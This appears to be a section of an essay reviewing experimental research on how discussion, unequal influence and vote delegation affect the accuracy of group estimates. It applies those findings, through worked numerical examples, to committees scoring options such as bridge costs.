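Committees usually talk instead of exchanging numbers, and talking gives some people much more influence than others. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, compared discussion with exchanging estimates, using 4,000 people in groups of 20. In half of the groups, members discussed one estimate in an online chat for three minutes. In the other half, they only saw each other's estimates and revised their own.

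Neither chatting nor exchanging figures reliably made the group's mean more accurate. The mean improved in 54% of the groups that chatted and 45% of those that exchanged figures, and neither result differed clearly from chance. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the gain found in decentralised networks, although groups still tended to improve when their more accurate members revised less.

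The share of members who began on the same side of the mean as the truth predicted the effect of discussion. Discussion improved the mean in 69% of groups where this share was more than half, but in only 40% of groups where it was less than half. When members exchanged figures instead, the share made little difference to how often groups improved.

Discussion gives extra influence to a group's most talkative member. Groups were more likely to improve when that person's initial estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the true value, but talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones.

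The three judgements of X are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.60. If X is really worth 0.55, Ana and Ben are both below the mean, as is the true value, so a randomly chosen talker would pull the group in the right direction two times out of three. If X is worth 0.70, only Chloe would pull it in the right direction. The result is then closer to the true value than the plain mean if she has between 33% and 78% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, and it is exactly right at 56%. Above 78%, the group overshoots the true value by more than the plain mean falls short of it.

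*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar conclusion from four experiments with 2,885 people. The effect of a centralised network depends on how the first estimates are distributed, so the same network can help on one question and hurt on another. A committee knows its own estimates but not which side of their mean the truth is on, so it can't apply this finding directly. It could do so if earlier estimates of the same kind had nearly always been too low, as cost estimates might be.

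### Better individuals, worse groups

Some studies of discussion report clearer benefits because they measure improvement in individual estimates instead. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, had students answer 16 questions, talk online for 90 seconds per question in groups of 8 to 10, and answer again. Individual estimates improved significantly on 75% of the questions. Students who answered twice on their own did not improve significantly on any.

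An improvement in individual estimates doesn't mean that the group's average improved. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, separate the two using squared errors:

$$\text{average individual error}=\text{error of the group mean}+\text{variance of the estimates}$$

Suppose X is worth 0.70. Before anyone revises, the average squared error of Ana, Ben and Chloe is 0.057, of which 0.010 is the squared error of their mean and 0.047 is the variance. After repeated averaging, weighted by their trust in one another, all three hold the value 0.586. The variance is then zero, so the average squared error and the squared error of the mean are both 0.013. Each member is closer to the truth than before, but the group's mean is further from it.

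Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six experiments, including those by Gürçay and colleagues and both experiments with online groups. Estimates moved closer together in 90% of the trials. People who revised their answers after open discussion or a decentralised exchange were likely to improve even when their group's mean got worse, and the most accurate people also benefited.

Members who will each make their own decision afterwards have a good reason to talk. A committee choosing a bridge needs a single cost estimate, so the error of the combined estimate matters more than the errors of individual members. Taking the plain mean of the estimates members made before talking already lets their errors cancel, without anyone having to revise their estimate.

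### When unequal influence helps

The same analysis gives a condition that applies to any member weights that add up to 1, whether they come from trust, citations or talking the most. If x̄ is the plain mean and G the weighted one, then

$$G-\bar x=s\,c_v\,r$$

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates, c_v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and r is the correlation between members' weights and their estimates. For X, the weights from repeated averaging (0.286, 0.429 and 0.286) give 0.216 × 0.202 × (−0.327) = −0.014, which moves the group from 0.600 to 0.586.

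This shift makes the group more accurate if it is towards the truth and less than twice the plain mean's error. The weights above therefore reduce the error if X's true value is 0.55 and increase it if the true value is 0.70. Unequal weights that are uncorrelated with the estimates do not change the mean.

*How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves the general principle that social influence improves a group's accuracy if relatively accurate members have relatively more power, and reduces it if they have less. On a single question, however, giving relatively accurate members more power can still, by chance, make the group less accurate. Suppose X is worth 0.70 and Ben gets a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 each for Ana and Chloe. Ben's error is 0.20, the same as Chloe's and smaller than Ana's 0.30, so the extra weight goes to a relatively accurate member.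 Yet the group's value falls to 0.56, and its error rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

However, Ben is also the member closest to the mean. Pilgrim and Becker call the correlation between influence and accuracy "calibration" (not in Cooke's sense) and the correlation between influence and closeness to the mean "herding". In this example, calibration is 0.50 and herding is 0.79. Groups tend to improve when calibration is greater than herding, after adjusting both for how widely errors and distances from the mean vary.

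Davis's social judgement scheme produces herding by design, so it relies on the members whose judgements are closest to the others' also being the more accurate ones. Strong calibration can also fail, since giving all the weight to Ben or Chloe, who share the smallest individual error, would produce twice the error of the plain mean.

### Passing votes to people who know more

Newer experiments test whether people give influence to others sensibly. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) studies groups that must find which of two answers is right, where each member can either vote or delegate their vote to an expert. The researchers identify the experts correctly, which removes the hardest part of social weighting.

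Even so, delegation can easily go too far. For example, if one expert in a group of five is right 70% of the time, the other four are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 71.7% of the time. If one of the others delegates to the expert, this rises to 72.0%. If two delegate, the expert controls three of the five votes, so the group is right only 70% of the time.

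In the laboratory, people delegated two to three times as often as was best for the group. In three of four comparisons, groups that could delegate did slightly worse than groups in which everyone voted. Mooers and colleagues then used the experimental data to simulate more than 100,000 repetitions. When the two methods gave different answers, voting by everyone was right more than two-thirds of the time.

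A second experiment gave people no figures about their own or the experts' accuracy. They judged which way dots were moving on a screen, and could delegate to those in the top fifth on recent performance. This time, voting by everyone was the most accurate method, letting people abstain was slightly less accurate, and delegation was the least accurate. In the laboratory, groups whose members could abstain had done at least as well as groups in which everyone voted. Abstaining also lets unsure members reduce their influence without giving one person extra votes.

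Mooers and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Berinsky and colleagues that comes closer to a real committee, because members knew each other and chose their own delegates for general knowledge questions. There were encouraging signs that votes went to more competent people, but the groups did not answer significantly more questions correctly than under majority voting. The experiment had few observations, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

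*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) reviews theoretical work that points to the same danger. If many people delegate to the same few members, those members' mistakes can determine the group's decision. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) proposes a safeguard that weights members by assessed performance but limits each member's influence, and compares it in theory with majority voting. In the group of five, a limit of two votes would have kept the expert from deciding alone.

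Online courses face a related problem when students grade each other's essays. *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights* (2024) describes an earlier scheme that first gives trust values to students who graded an essay the instructor had also graded, then extends trust to students who graded the same essays as they did. Trust still spreads through a network, but the initial values come from comparison with a reference answer instead of people's opinions of each other. A committee could do the same with a few past projects whose final costs it knows.

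### From one quantity to a ranking

No published study appears to have compared social and equal weights in a real multi-criteria decision and checked which gave the better result. This section therefore has to rely on evidence about judgements of single quantities, which applies to only part of the problem.

The evidence applies most directly to factual scores. When members estimate what X will cost, their errors can cancel out, a talkative member can mislead them, and a record of tested estimates can help to set their weights. The nuclear panels and the workshops are better guides than the online experiments because their participants were specialists answering questions in their own field. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát warn that their groups of anonymous strangers may understate the effects of status and established relationships.

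Even for factual scores, better estimates don't always mean a better ranking. X leads Y by only 0.01 under the plain mean, and cost has a criterion weight of 0.5. If the group's cost score for X is 0.10 too high, X's overall value is 0.05 too high, and correcting the error makes Y the winner. But if the cost scores for both alternatives are 0.10 too high, X's lead doesn't change. A test of accuracy on single quantities would still count that shared error against the group.

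The experiments provide no evidence about criterion weights, because these have no true value to be compared with. X's overall value of 0.60 combines facts with value judgements, so it has a true value only after the group has settled the criterion weights.

Committees also invent options, such as a cheaper way to make X safe. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, distinguishes this kind of problem solving from estimation, where the key network property is centralisation. Averaging helps with estimation because errors can cancel, but it doesn't turn two bridge designs into a better one.

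A council could test this directly and fairly easily. Before a series of small projects, it could record each member's cost estimate in pounds and how much they trust each colleague's estimates. It could then compare the trust-weighted average, the plain mean and the median with the final bills. The records would also show whether trust changed the ranking of the bids, but not what the rejected bids would have cost.
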